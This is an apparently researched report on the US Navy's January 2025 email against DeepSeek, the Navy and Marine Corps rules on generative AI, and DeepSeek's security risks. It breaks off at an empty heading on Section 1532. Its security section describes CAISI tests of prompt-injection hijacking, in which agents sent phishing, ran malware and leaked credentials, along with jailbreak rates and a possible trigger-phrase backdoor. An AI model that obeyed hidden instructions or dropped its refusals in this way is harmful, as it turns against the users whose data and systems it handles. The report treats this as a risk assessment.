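# The US Navy's January 2025 instruction not to use DeepSeek, and the generative AI tools it later approved

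## What did the Navy tell its staff about DeepSeek in January 2025?

On 24 January 2025, people on an internal US Navy mailing list received an email instructing them not to use the Chinese company DeepSeek's AI model for work or in private. Four days later the press reported that the Navy had banned DeepSeek, and the Navy replied that the email had only reminded a small group of staff about existing rules.

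### The department, the company and the security rules

The Department of the Navy includes both the Navy and the Marine Corps, as DefenseScoop notes, so a rule made for the department binds both. The Secretary of the Navy, a civilian, runs it under the Department of Defense (also called the Department of War since September 2025). The Navy's most senior officer, the Chief of Naval Operations, answers to the secretary. The department's chief information officer (CIO) sets its rules on information technology, including generative AI, which is software that produces text, images, code or other content on request. Staff lower down can pass on these rules and give orders to their own people, but they cannot write policy for the whole department, a distinction central to much of the later argument about the email.

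DeepSeek is an AI developer in Hangzhou, China, owned by a hedge fund there. In January 2025 it released R1, a "reasoning" model, which works through a problem in intermediate steps before giving an answer. According to CNBC's *U.S. Navy bans use of DeepSeek due to ‘security and ethical concerns’*, R1 rivalled OpenAI's technology, and DeepSeek's app had overtaken ChatGPT at the top of Apple's App Store. The company had also said in December that it built a large language model in two months for less than $6 million. On Monday 27 January, shares in the chipmakers Nvidia and Broadcom each fell 17 percent because investors feared that AI might need much less expensive hardware than they had assumed. The Navy had sent its email before that weekend, but it became news on the Tuesday, when DeepSeek was already getting heavy coverage.

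Anyone who opens DeepSeek's app or website is typing into a service that the company runs itself. Under its privacy policy, as Bloomberg's *Pentagon workers used DeepSeek’s chatbot for days before block* explained, DeepSeek stores user data on servers in China and governs it under Chinese law. But DeepSeek also publishes R1's open weights, the numerical parameters that make up the trained model. Anyone can download these and run the model on their own hardware without contacting the company, and a prompt typed into such a copy need never reach China. Bloomberg had an example from inside the Pentagon: Nicolas Chaillan, the founder of an authorised software platform named Ask Sage, said that thousands of Defense Department personnel were using DeepSeek through it with no direct connection to Chinese servers. (The number is Chaillan's own, and Chaillan was selling the platform.)

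An organisation that wants to ban DeepSeek has to decide whether to ban the app, the weights or both. The US Department of Energy banned both. According to the University of Idaho's *DeepSeek Access Restrictions Memo August 2025* (2025), which relayed the ban to researchers, it covers downloadable open weights on any device the department owns or has paid for, and on anything connected to its networks.

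The military's ordinary security rules are based on the type of information, not on who made the software. Public information is material that officials have cleared for anyone to see. Law or policy requires staff to protect controlled unclassified information (CUI), such as personnel files and technical data about equipment. Classified information, which officials mark Confidential, Secret or Top Secret, must stay on separate networks. Much everyday office material is neither CUI nor cleared for release, and staff are not free to publish it either.

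The Pentagon grades cloud services by the sensitivity of the information they can handle, on a scale of "impact levels". Impact Level 2 (IL2) is for public and other low-risk information, IL4 is for CUI, IL5 is for CUI that needs stronger protection and for unclassified national security systems, and IL6 is for information classified Secret. In October 2024, the U.S. Marine Corps' *Communicating the Availability of Authorized NIPR and SIPR LLM Capabilities* pointed Marines to NIPRGPT, an IL4 chatbot with an Air Force help desk. Places were limited, and latecomers might have to join a waiting list.

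A system also needs an authority to operate, a formal decision by a responsible official that its security risks are acceptable for government use. NAVWAR, the Navy command that buys information systems, has told prospective suppliers of one AI product that they must patch serious flaws within 14 days of discovery to keep this authority. The public version of a chatbot, American or Chinese, runs on its maker's servers, which none of these approvals cover. A general rule against such tools could therefore exclude DeepSeek's app even before the Navy knew about it.

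### What the email contained

CNBC published excerpts from the email on Tuesday 28 January, and later coverage has relied on them. The sender, whom CNBC did not name, addressed the recipients as "shipmates" and introduced "a critical update regarding a new AI model called DeepSeek". The sender said it was "imperative" that team members not use DeepSeek's AI "for any work-related tasks or personal use", and told them to "refrain from downloading, installing, or using the DeepSeek model in any capacity". The sender cited "potential security and ethical concerns associated with the model's origin and usage". A Navy spokesperson confirmed to CNBC that the email was genuine and linked it to the department CIO's policy on generative AI.

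The Navy email is worded as an order, and it goes further than workplace technology rules usually do because it covers private life. Reuters' *US Commerce department bureaus ban China's DeepSeek on government devices, sources say*, published in March 2025, describes a mass email to Commerce Department staff that prohibited DeepSeek's apps and websites by name, but only on government-furnished equipment. Commerce employees could presumably still install the app on their own phones, which the Navy email, taken literally, did not allow sailors to do.

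The Navy sender also didn't distinguish between the app and the weights, at least in the parts of the message CNBC quoted. A ban on "downloading" or "installing" the "model" would cover a copy running on an isolated laptop as well as the app on a phone, and "in any capacity" would seem to cover DeepSeek on an authorised platform such as Ask Sage. The sender may have deliberately chosen the widest possible ban, but it seems at least as likely that they used "model" loosely, as most people did that week, for anything with DeepSeek's name on it.

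The fragments CNBC quoted give few details about the reasons for the instruction. The concerns were "potential", which suggests a precaution rather than the result of an investigation. "Origin" presumably means China. "Usage" could refer to what DeepSeek does with the data people type in, or to what people might do with its answers. Nothing CNBC quoted explains the ethical concerns. They might include Chinese censorship of the model's answers or the way DeepSeek gathered its training data, but these are guesses, and the Navy's spokespeople did not explain the concerns in their published replies.

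CNBC traced the sender's warning to an advisory from a "Naval Air Warcraft Center Division Cyber Workforce Manger", which TechSpot corrected to Naval Air Warfare Center Division Cyber Workforce Manager. The center does research, engineering and testing for naval aviation. It has one division for aircraft and another for weapons, and the title as printed doesn't identify which one was involved. The advisory came from an official in a technical organisation rather than from the CIO's office, which makes the department's AI rules. That official may well have been applying the CIO's policy, but nobody has published the advisory, so outsiders can't compare the two.

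### A ban or a reminder?

CNBC used the word "bans" in its headline but wrote more mildly in its opening sentence that the Navy had "instructed its members to avoid using" DeepSeek's technology. CNBC took the email to be an all-hands memo to the Navy because it went to a mailing list named "OpNav", which CNBC expanded as "Operational Navy".

That expansion of "OpNav" is wrong. The U.S. Navy's archived page *Navy Organization* (2014) uses the name for the Office of the Chief of Naval Operations, which consists of the chief, the vice chief, the deputies and other senior officers, together with their staffs. The U.S. Code's *Office of the Chief of Naval Operations* section defines the office's job as assisting the Secretary of the Navy. Its members include the Surgeon General of the Navy, the Chief of Chaplains, and any sailors, Marines and civilians assigned to it. Because OpNav is a headquarters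 staff, a message sent to all of it would still not reach the crews of the fleet's ships.

Other outlets gave the same mistaken impression. Wccftech's *China’s DeepSeek AI Faces First Ban After Navy Email* said that the Navy had sent its directives to "sailors and other servicemembers", and ClearanceJobs, a site for people with security clearances, described a memo to sailors and civilian personnel. Neither wording is strictly false, since the recipients presumably were sailors and civilians of some kind, but a reader would naturally assume that everyone in those groups had received the message.

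Within the next two days, a Navy official told Business Insider, as TechSpot relayed it, that the email went to fewer than 40 people and that others then circulated it more widely. The War Department's *Chains of Command* page gives the Navy 340,000 active-duty sailors, so 40 people would be about one for every 8,500. The official was anonymous and had an obvious interest in making the affair sound small. The figure is also a little hard to reconcile with CNBC's account, because OPNAV as a whole must employ far more than 40 people. Most likely the mailing list served one office within OPNAV, but neither CNBC nor the Navy has published the names on it. The official's account is believable because the real meaning of "OpNav", which doesn't depend on anyone's word, also suggests a limited audience.

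Cmdr. Tim Hawkins, a Navy spokesman, told Stars and Stripes, the newspaper that covers the US armed forces, in an email that the press had misread the message as a specific ban on DeepSeek. He said the message was meant to remind sailors of an existing prohibition and mentioned DeepSeek only as "the most recent example of how the standing guidance applies". The newspaper cited a September 2023 Department of the Navy memo for that prohibition. Lt. Cmdr. Lauren Chatmas similarly told Bloomberg that the Navy already had guidance against using open-source AI systems for official work, and that recent internal correspondence had mentioned DeepSeek in connection with it.

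How well does "reminder" fit the words of the email? On one point it fits quite well. The spokesperson who first spoke to CNBC had already tied the email to the CIO's policy, before there was any headline to play down, so the Navy did not invent the link afterwards. Other points fit less well. A sender who announces "a critical update" about "a new AI model called DeepSeek" has made DeepSeek the subject of the message, not an illustration in it. (The rest of the email might soften this, if anyone were to publish it.)

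The email's ban on personal use is harder to explain. In the fuller statement that TechSpot quoted, the standing guidance was against using "any publicly accessible, open-source AI programs or systems for official work", and Chatmas also spoke of official work. If the guidance covered only official work, the email went beyond a reminder by also prohibiting personal use. None of the spokespeople's published replies addresses this. The sender may have overstated the rule or added to it on purpose, and the published evidence doesn't show which.

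The Navy's phrase "publicly accessible, open-source" is also imprecise. DeepSeek's R1 is both. ChatGPT is publicly accessible but not open source, yet the official who spoke to Business Insider said the 2023 guidance against service members using such tools covered it too. TechSpot reported in the same short article that the Navy had "officially banned" DeepSeek and that it had sent a reminder to fewer than 40 people.

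Members of Congress used the Navy's description. On 10 February, Senator Ted Budd (2025) and three colleagues, including the Democrat and former Navy pilot Mark Kelly, wrote to the Pentagon's acting CIO about staff who had used DeepSeek on work devices. They had good reason to cite a Navy ban on DeepSeek if they believed there was one, but they wrote instead that the Navy had "issued guidance against using open-source AI systems for official work", and asked what the other services were doing.

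### The search for a Navy-wide order

The email of 24 January was neither an ALNAV nor a NAVADMIN, the standard messages Navy leaders use to instruct everybody. An ALNAV goes to all Navy units and the Marine Corps, while a NAVADMIN is specific to the Navy, according to MyNavy HR's *ALNAV and NAVADMIN Messages* page. MyNavy HR lists 95 ALNAVs for 2025, and none has DeepSeek or artificial intelligence in its title, so the Navy does not appear to have issued the instruction later as an ALNAV either.

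The two Navy messages best suited to a warning about DeepSeek, both from February 2025, mentioned neither DeepSeek nor AI. On 18 February, Vice Adm. Karl Thomas, OPNAV's deputy chief for information warfare, released the U.S. Navy's *Navy Operations Security (OPSEC)* (2025), a NAVADMIN reminding all personnel that adversaries piece together unclassified details from social media and websites. Nine days later, in the U.S. Navy's *Foreign Adversary Targeting of United States Navy and Marine Corps Personnel* (2025), the acting Secretary of the Navy warned the whole department about foreign intelligence services that use social networks, fake job offers and malicious apps. Thomas's message also shows that an OPNAV office could reach the entire Navy by NAVADMIN, whereas whoever sent the January email used an office mailing list.

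The Marine Corps is also part of the Department of the Navy, and its guidance shows no sign of a DeepSeek order either. Two weeks after the email, its headquarters issued *Communicating the Release of USMC Guidance on Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which encouraged commanders to "advocate for the use of generative AI tools" where appropriate and did not mention DeepSeek. In January 2026, the Marine Corps' *Enterprise Generative Artificial Intelligence Availability and Governance* cited four earlier documents on generative AI: one from the Department of Defense, one from the Department of the Navy and two from the Marines. If the Department of the Navy had issued a separate order on DeepSeek, this would have been a natural place to cite it.

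Bloomberg reported the week of the email that the Air Force had no specific guidance on DeepSeek, and that some service members were still discussing whether to write new policies explicitly banning Chinese models.

No published Navy-wide order naming DeepSeek has been found, though the evidence is better for some channels than for others. It is incomplete for NAVADMINs. The U.S. Navy's *NAVADMIN* page shows a run of titles from autumn 2025, numbered 205 to 228 with a couple of gaps, and none of them mentions DeepSeek. Individual commands can also issue their own orders, which seldom appear on a public website. The January email never appeared on one, and the public knows of it only because CNBC reported it.

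## Which generative AI tools did Navy rules allow at the time?

The Navy had no separate order on DeepSeek, so the January email relied on existing rules. Hawkins pointed to a memo that Jane Rathbun, then the department's acting CIO, had issued on 6 September 2023, when ChatGPT was less than a year old. Rathbun advised against some uses of commercial chatbots, which was much milder than the prohibition the Navy described in 2025. By then the Pentagon also had its own chatbots, though the Marine Corps publicised them much better than the Navy did.

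### Rathbun's memo of September 2023

According to Federal News Network, which published the fullest account of the memo, Rathbun's main worry was that large language models, the programs behind chatbots, save every prompt people give them. A sailor who pasted a ship's repair schedule into ChatGPT would be giving it to OpenAI. Doing this with sensitive or classified material could amount to an accidental release. Rathbun therefore applied the department's existing policy on sensitive information and on "distribution A" material, which officials have cleared for unlimited public release.

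(Strictly speaking, the company that runs a chatbot stores the prompts, not the model.)

Rathbun also required users to fact-check the output, consider whether its sources were credible and watch for intellectual property problems, because models can "hallucinate", or give false information that looks right. Programmers had to review AI-written code and test it away from live systems before anyone used it. If users broke the rules or created a vulnerability, the leaders of their organisation would be responsible. That may be one reason a manager in January 2025 would rather make a warning too broad than too narrow.

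Rathbun said the department planned to offer language models under its own rules on Jupiter, the Navy's data and analytics platform. In the meantime, commercial models such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Bard and Meta's LLaMA were "not recommended for operational use cases" until the department had investigated and approved the security controls they needed.

The phrase "not recommended" in Rathbun's Navy memo is advice. Three weeks later the Space Force issued a ban, telling its members that web-based generative AI tools "are not authorized" on government systems without specific approval, according to Bloomberg Law's *Space Force Pauses Generative AI Based on Security Concerns* (2023). It also barred them from putting any government data into such tools. The published passages of the Navy memo contain nothing so strict about commercial models.

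The word "operational" is harder to interpret, because defence officials use it in both a narrow and a broad sense. Navy Captain M. Xavier Lugo, who led the Pentagon's generative AI task force, saw public models as useful for first drafts and other tasks "not specific to operational pieces of the DOD", as quoted in DefenseScoop's *New interim DOD guidance ‘delves into the risks’ of generative AI*. In this narrow sense, drafting a routine letter is not operational. But Department of the Air Force officials wrote in the *NIPRGPT Cybersecurity FAQ* (2025) that people could use the service's own chatbot for "operational purposes" because it had an authority to operate, and there the word seems to mean any real work as opposed to testing. Federal News Network quoted no definition, so it is unclear whether Rathbun meant the narrow sense, in which case the memo did not cover much office work, or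 the broad one, in which case it advised against using ChatGPT for almost anything on duty.

### The Pentagon's rules for all the services

Lugo spoke shortly after the Pentagon issued interim guidance to all the services in autumn 2023. The Pentagon kept the document internal, but a spokesperson described it to DefenseScoop. The services and agencies were to document the risks of each use of generative AI, decide which risks they could accept and plan how to reduce the rest, rather than ban the tools outright. Staff could not enter classified information or CUI into publicly available tools. Officials also had to approve any text, code or data for public release before anyone used it as input.

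Under the requirement for public release, a sailor could ask ChatGPT to shorten a press release that the Navy had already published, but not an internal draft of it, even if the draft contained nothing secret.

The Pentagon encouraged the services to publish tighter rules of their own, and their approaches differed. The Space Force had paused use of the tools. By July 2024, the Army was encouraging soldiers to use commercial AI such as ChatGPT, according to *Army Advocates Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence by Soldiers* (2024), while other services were still hesitating to approve it for regular use.

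The Pentagon followed its interim guidance with a "Guidelines and Guardrails" memo in July 2024. That December its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) released a set of assessments for people running AI projects, described in CDAO's *GenAI Toolkit Operationalizes Guidelines & Guardrails Memo* (2024). The office also worried about staff who would use public chatbots regardless of the rules. CDAO's *Task Force Lima Executive Summary* (2024) recommended expanding two military chatbots, NIPRGPT and CamoGPT, to avoid "inadvertent spills" of information through commercial services. The office also wanted to maintain a dashboard of language models with an authority to operate, so that commands could look up which ones they were allowed to use.

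### How the Navy described its rule in January 2025

When DeepSeek became news, several people described the Navy's existing rule to the press, and no two of their accounts match completely. Hawkins, writing to Stars and Stripes (2025), referred to "publicly accessible, open-source AI programs or systems". The newspaper wrote that sailors were "prohibited" from using these, but it did not put that word in quotation marks, so it may not be Hawkins's. A few lines later it wrote that the 2023 memo "cautions against" AI in operational settings, which is closer to Rathbun's wording. The senators' February letter to the Pentagon, published by the Office of Senator Budd (2025), uses "open-source" but omits "publicly accessible".

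| Description of the rule | Tools covered | Uses covered | How strict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rathbun's memo, September 2023 (Federal News Network) | Commercial models such as ChatGPT, Bard and LLaMA | "Operational use cases" | Not recommended until security approval |
| Email of 24 January 2025 | The DeepSeek model | Work and personal use | Prohibited |
| Hawkins (Stars and Stripes) | "Publicly accessible, open-source" AI | No limit given | Prohibited, in the newspaper's paraphrase |
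| Navy spokesperson (TechSpot) | "Publicly accessible, open-source" AI | Official work | "Guidance against" |
| Navy official speaking to Business Insider (TechSpot) | Generative AI tools, including ChatGPT | No limit given | Told not to use |
| Senators' letter (Office of Senator Budd) | "Open-source AI systems" | Official work | "Guidance against" |

These differences would have mattered to a sailor trying to follow the rule. The email forbids using DeepSeek's app at home to plan a holiday, and so does Hawkins's version if it really wasn't limited to official work. The spokesperson's version doesn't forbid it, and Rathbun's memo has no obvious bearing on it, since planning a holiday is not an operational use case. The versions also differ on using ChatGPT to draft an office email. This was off limits according to the official who spoke to Business Insider, but a rule against tools that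 are both publicly accessible and open source would not forbid it.

The term "open-source" causes most of the confusion here, because Rathbun was worried about where prompts go, which depends on who runs the tool and not on whether its weights are open. Rathbun's list of commercial models included LLaMA, whose weights Meta had released, as well as models from OpenAI and Google, which had kept their weights private. Taken literally, the senators' shortened version would allow ChatGPT, which sends prompts to a private company, but forbid a copy of LLaMA on a locked-down Navy server, even though the prompts would stay on that server.

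Presumably nobody intended that. In military and intelligence work, "open source" has long meant "available to the public", as in open-source intelligence, and the Navy's spokespeople may have been using it in this sense. "Publicly accessible" and "open-source" would then mean nearly the same thing, and the rule would cover ChatGPT, as the official told Business Insider it did.

Even on this reading, the Navy's descriptions were stricter than the memo's published wording. Rathbun's advice applied only until the department approved security controls, a condition that none of the spokespeople's published replies mentioned. The ban on personal use also has no apparent basis in the memo.

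### The chatbots and rules the Marine Corps announced

The clearest public statement of what people in the Department of the Navy could use was MARADMIN 496/24, a message to the whole U.S. Marine Corps in October 2024. It announced two authorised chatbots "for use on government systems and with government data". The Army's AI Integration Center had developed one, CamoGPT, and the Air Force and its research laboratory had developed the other, NIPRGPT.

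CamoGPT ran on the military's unclassified network at Impact Level 5 (IL5), where it could handle controlled unclassified information, and on its Secret network at IL6. NIPRGPT ran only on the unclassified network. In both, users could upload documents and ask questions about them. The software found relevant passages in the files and gave them to the model along with the question, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. The Marine Corps suggested fairly routine jobs for CamoGPT, such as helping to write award citations, summarising reports and drafting weekly situation reports. For NIPRGPT it suggested composing complex emails, developing policy documents and writing code. The Marine Corps warned that both tools were experimental and that their output could be entirely wrong, so people had to review it before using it.

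NIPRGPT's grade was probably IL5. The Marine Corps and, in July 2025, the Department of the Air Force both gave that grade, although the sign-up instructions in the Marine Corps message mentioned limited "IL4 user spaces". The Air Force barred users from entering anything classified, as well as export-controlled data, health records and personally identifiable information, some of which is CUI. It also stated that NIPRGPT had never loaded or accessed "nation state actor" models, which presumably means that it had not used DeepSeek's open weights.

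NIPRGPT reached 80,000 users within three months of its June 2024 launch, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon Brings ChatGPT into Its Official AI Tool Set*. But users needed network access as well as permission, and in April 2025 the Army blocked NIPRGPT from its networks.

On 4 December 2024 the Marines added detailed rules in *United States Marine Corps Guidance on Generative Artificial Intelligence* (NAVMC 5239.1). Developers had to record where their training data came from, test their systems repeatedly and get security approval before using government data to train a model. They also had to make it easy for users to see which systems used generative AI and to reject its output. Users were responsible for what they typed in and for any output they accepted. They had to label documents made with AI and "distrust and verify all outputs prior to use".

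Commands had to register their AI tools, assess the risks and set up groups of specialists to find out which tools suited which jobs. They also had to know who their developers and system owners were. Breaking Defense's *‘Distrust and verify’* (2025) linked this requirement to the many companies that, after ChatGPT became popular, sold AI products as their own but passed customers' questions to OpenAI or another public service. A command that bought one of these products could have been sending its data to a public chatbot without realising.

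The Marine Corps also discouraged commands from banning generative AI and asked them to weigh its benefits and risks instead. The rules didn't prevent commanders from excluding a single product such as DeepSeek, and they required commands to make sure that anyone using generative AI on commercial networks obtained an authority to operate.

That requirement is hard to reconcile with the rules for individual users. The Marine Corps evidently expected some Marines to use public chatbots, because it made them responsible for the information they entered into "publicly accessible GenAI systems". Yet no ordinary Marine could get an authority to operate for ChatGPT. Perhaps the requirement was meant for systems that a command buys or builds, and the rule on individual responsibility was meant for everything else, but the Marine Corps did not say so explicitly.

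The U.S. Marine Corps' public communications directorate told its Marines to use only AI that the Defense Department had approved, and not to use it to create photo-realistic images, video or news stories for the public. It issued these rules on 30 December in *Guiding Principles for the Ethical Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

Many Marines may not have known about the new guidance, NAVMC 5239.1, when the DeepSeek story broke. It took effect immediately, but the Marine Corps did not announce it in a Corps-wide message until February 2025.

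### What sailors could use

No Navy equivalent of the Marines' October 2024 message has turned up, so it is less clear which tools sailors could use. When NIPRGPT opened, the Air Force Research Laboratory invited airmen, members of the Space Force and contractors to register, but did not mention sailors. The Marines' message shows that the Air Force later gave at least one other service access. Since Marines could get accounts, some sailors probably had them too, but the Navy does not seem to have told sailors publicly that they could.

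The Navy's own tools were less useful for general work. In 2023 the Navy launched Amelia, a conversational help desk meant for fixing IT problems rather than drafting reports. The wider help desk service would support over a million people, according to GovWin IQ's *Navy Artificial Intelligence Efforts Continue to Expand* (2024). A general chatbot called DoN GPT was still a prototype in June 2025, when its team was preparing for another round of beta trials (DefenseScoop, 2025). Rathbun had promised access through Jupiter in 2023, but nothing published shows that ordinary sailors had it by January 2025.

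The Naval Postgraduate School, a graduate university for officers, took a more relaxed view of public chatbots. Its provost encouraged staff and students to explore tools "like ChatGPT" in teaching, learning and research, provided they did so ethically and safely and students asked their teachers first. On the same page, the school's *Official Guidance* lists Rathbun's memo among the rules to follow. Coursework is a special case because it is so far from operational use. Still, the school saw no conflict between the memo and using ChatGPT, which suggests that the memo did not ban ChatGPT for all official work.

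In January 2025, a sailor with a CamoGPT or NIPRGPT account could use that tool for much unclassified work. A sailor without an account could probably still use a public chatbot for non-operational tasks with publicly released information, unless their command had forbidden it. The Navy left this second option out of its accounts to the press that month.

### Was the 2023 memo still in force?

The U.S. Marine Corps marks Rathbun's memo as "superseded" in the reference list of NAVMC 5239.1. In the text, it takes its definitions from a "DON (Department of the Navy) Guidance on the Development and Use of GenAI", which would be an obvious successor to the memo. But it cites this guidance as reference (p), which in the list is a 2021 Pentagon memo on responsible AI.

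The mismatch looks like careless editing, as other letters are wrong too. The text cites the Pentagon's cybersecurity instruction as reference (h), but it is (i) in the list, and cites the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI as (i), but they are (d) in the list. Most likely someone rearranged the list without updating the text, and left out the newer Navy guidance.

No public copy of that guidance has turned up. There is some reason to think that it existed, at least as a draft. The definition of generative AI that the Marines attributed to it closely follows the one in President Biden's executive order on AI, which came out almost eight weeks after Rathbun's memo. (The drafters could also have copied the definition directly from the order, which is on their list.)

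Other officials still treated the 2023 memo as current. The Marines' communications directorate cited it on 30 December 2024, less than four weeks after NAVMC 5239.1 had called it superseded. Hawkins relied on it in January 2025, and the U.S. Marine Corps cited it again in January 2026, in the message that made GenAI.mil its standard platform. The 2026 citation is weak evidence, because staff often copy references from one message to the next. That message cited the memo as a basis for moving everyone onto a single platform, a subject that no published account of the memo mentions.

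Hawkins's reliance on the memo is stronger evidence, since a Navy spokesman answering questions about the current rule had every reason to cite the newest one. The most likely explanation is that the department had drafted a replacement by December 2024 and the Marines marked the old memo as superseded too early. The department may instead have issued the replacement only internally, and the press office either didn't know about it or preferred to cite the older document. The next public department-wide memo on generative AI dates from January 2026 and covers GenAI.mil, as ExecutiveGov reported. If an internal replacement was in force in January 2025, the Navy was defending the DeepSeek email with a superseded memo, and the rule that applied to sailors that month has never been published.

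## Was DeepSeek a security risk, and how did its exclusion become law?

Rathbun had advised against commercial chatbots in general. The worries about DeepSeek in particular are that users' data goes to China, that the apps are badly made, and that the models are easier to misuse than American ones. Only the last worry still applies when someone runs the model weights on a computer DeepSeek can't reach. In December 2025 Congress excluded everything DeepSeek develops, including the weights, from Pentagon systems.

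### Data sent to China

The main evidence that DeepSeek was a security risk is its own privacy policy. The company keeps user data in China and complies with government requests for it, according to Axios' *The U.S. government is treating DeepSeek better than Anthropic* (2026). The Department of Homeland Security said in an order, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026), that Chinese law gives the government's cyber and intelligence services extensive access to private companies' infrastructure. It also warned that DeepSeek collects personal details when someone opens an account and may "digitally fingerprint" users, or recognise their devices by their particular settings.

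American chatbot companies store prompts too, but the Chinese government can demand the ones DeepSeek stores. This matters for a navy even when no single prompt is sensitive. If a dozen sailors on one ship ask about the same pump, or about restaurants in the same port, anyone who can read all the prompts together learns something about the ship. No published evidence has turned up that Chinese officials have done this with American military prompts. The concern is that they could, and an outsider would have great difficulty finding out if they had.

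### Flaws in the apps and servers

DeepSeek's poor engineering also exposes users to people other than the Chinese government. The Tennessee AI Advisory Council's *DeepSeek AI Security Assessment* (2025) reported that the Android app used outdated encryption with "hardcoded" keys. These keys are built into the app, so someone who extracts one may be able to decrypt users' data. The security company Wiz found a DeepSeek database open to the internet without a password. The database held more than a million lines of data, including chat histories and the keys that let other software use DeepSeek's service. Homeland Security also cited research that found "multiple critical vulnerabilities" in the iPhone app.

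The Tennessee council relied on published articles, many from security companies, rather than its own tests. It also listed the US Navy among the organisations that had banned DeepSeek, as evidence of how widespread the concern was.

A company can fix flaws like these with an app update or a password. They were a good reason to keep the app off work phones in early 2025, but a weaker one for a permanent ban.

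### Faults in the models

The best evidence on DeepSeek's models comes from tests by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, released on 30 September 2025, compared three DeepSeek models (R1, an update named R1-0528, and V3.1) with four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4). CAISI used 19 public and private benchmarks.

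The most important result for the Navy concerns agents, models that can act on a user's behalf, for instance by sending email or running programs. An attacker can hijack an agent by hiding instructions in material it will read, such as a web page, so that it follows them instead of the user's request. Agents built on R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times as likely to follow such instructions as agents built on leading American models. In a simulated environment, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login credentials.

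This ratio is hard to judge because NIST's summary doesn't give the rates behind it. DeepSeek's agents would have followed hidden instructions about 12 percent of the time if the American rate was 1 percent, and about 60 percent of the time if it was 5 percent.

CAISI also tried "jailbreaking", which means wording a request so that a model drops its usual refusals. With a common technique, R1-0528 responded to 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. In earlier tests by the networking company Cisco, R1 blocked none of the harmful prompts, and OpenAI's GPT-4o, which is older than the models CAISI tested, blocked only 14 percent. (The Tennessee AI Advisory Council mistakenly gave 14 percent as the share of attacks on GPT-4o that succeeded.) A jailbreak requires a user who wants something harmful, which is unlikely of a sailor logged in to a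 monitored military platform, whereas hijacking can happen when an honest user gives the model a document containing malicious instructions.

In another test, DeepSeek's models repeated inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives four times as often as the American models. Such answers could mislead an officer preparing a brief on Taiwan, though they would do little harm to someone fixing a spreadsheet.

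CAISI was not neutral. President Trump's AI Action Plan had directed it to evaluate Chinese models, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the results as proof that "American AI dominates". Still, a slight bias in the choice of tests can't explain such a large gap on jailbreaks. All this evidence came eight months after the Navy's email, so the sender can't have relied on it.

### Does running the weights locally remove the risk?

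One objection to banning the weights is that running them on an isolated server avoids both the privacy policy and the flaws in the app. Nicolas Chaillan made much the same point about Ask Sage.

Running DeepSeek's model on a Navy server would not remove the faults CAISI found, because they are in the model itself. For example, an officer might ask an assistant that uses the model to sort incoming email, and one message might contain hidden instructions to forward the officer's contacts. If the assistant obeys, it sends the contacts out through the Navy's own mail system.

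Tennessee's AI Advisory Council warned that vendors might build cheap products on DeepSeek, some of which would send data to the company's servers in China. A buyer who thinks a product runs locally needs to check that it does.

Homeland Security went further and warned that the models "may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities". This is possible in principle, since a developer could train a model to write faulty code when a prompt contains a certain phrase, and this behavior would be hard to find. But the technical research in the order, as Bot Mutiny describes it, is about the iPhone app, and no published finding of sabotage in DeepSeek's weights has turned up.

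The objection is therefore right about data but only partly right about security. A chatbot that summarises public documents on an isolated server gives an attacker very little to exploit, whoever trained it. An agent with access to email and files is riskier, and CAISI's hijacking result is a good reason not to build one on the DeepSeek models it tested. The Department of Energy seems to have thought the question worth studying. FedScoop's *Department of Energy national labs study DeepSeek* reports that the department let two of its national laboratories examine the model even though it had banned DeepSeek, and that some elements might later be approved.

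NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026), the newest CAISI evaluation of a DeepSeek model found for this report, helps to show how much the Pentagon would lose by refusing the weights. In April 2026 CAISI ran V4 Pro's open weights on cloud hardware and tested them on nine benchmarks covering cyber tasks, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It then estimated each model's overall ability with a method from school testing. In this method, a model with ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability σ(θ − δ), where σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. When ability equals difficulty, the probability is 50 percent.

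On CAISI's scale, V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. Each extra 200 points triples the odds of solving a given task, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 12 times as high. CAISI put V4 Pro about eight months behind the American frontier, level with GPT-5. DeepSeek had reported results close to those of much newer American models, but it chose its own benchmarks, while CAISI had committed to its list in advance. V4 Pro trailed GPT-5.5 slightly on a public science test (90 percent against 96) and by much more on a private test of rewriting software in another language (44 against 78).

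V4 Pro did cost less than GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability, on five of seven benchmarks. Across all seven, its cost ranged from 53 percent less to 41 percent more. By excluding it, the Pentagon would give up some savings but not the best available model.

CAISI did not report any hijacking or jailbreaking tests of V4 Pro. Its security findings are about models from 2025, and the newer model may be better or worse.

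### DeepSeek on Pentagon networks

Defense Department employees used DeepSeek's chatbot on their work computers, which connected those computers to servers in China, for at least two days before the Pentagon moved to stop them, a defence official told Bloomberg. The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which runs the Pentagon's networks, began blocking the website late on Tuesday 28 January 2025. On Wednesday some users saw a "Website Blocked" notice, but others could still reach the site.

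Military personnel began downloading an earlier release of DeepSeek's code to their workstations in autumn 2024. Security teams weren't worried at the time because they hadn't realised it was Chinese. By late January some of the services were searching individual machines for code from Chinese chatbots. Blocking DeepSeek's website would not have removed files that people had already downloaded, or stopped anyone from using DeepSeek through Ask Sage.

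Bloomberg relied on two unnamed people for most of this and also reviewed internal correspondence. Neither source said how many employees had connected or what they had typed.

In a February letter published by the U.S. Senate (2025), Senators Budd and Kelly and their colleagues Eric Schmitt and Tommy Tuberville put ten questions to the acting CIO, Leslie Beavers, and requested answers by 4 March. They asked how many employees had connected to Chinese servers, whether the app was now off all Pentagon devices, and whether DISA thought the servers had been able to extract sensitive information. They also asked what had happened to the employees involved, and whether the Pentagon had acted on its inspector general's 2023 advice about mobile apps.

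No reply to the letter has been found. The senators cited Bloomberg's report as their source, so the letter doesn't independently confirm the incident. They did not ask about Ask Sage or locally run weights.

### What Section 1532 requires

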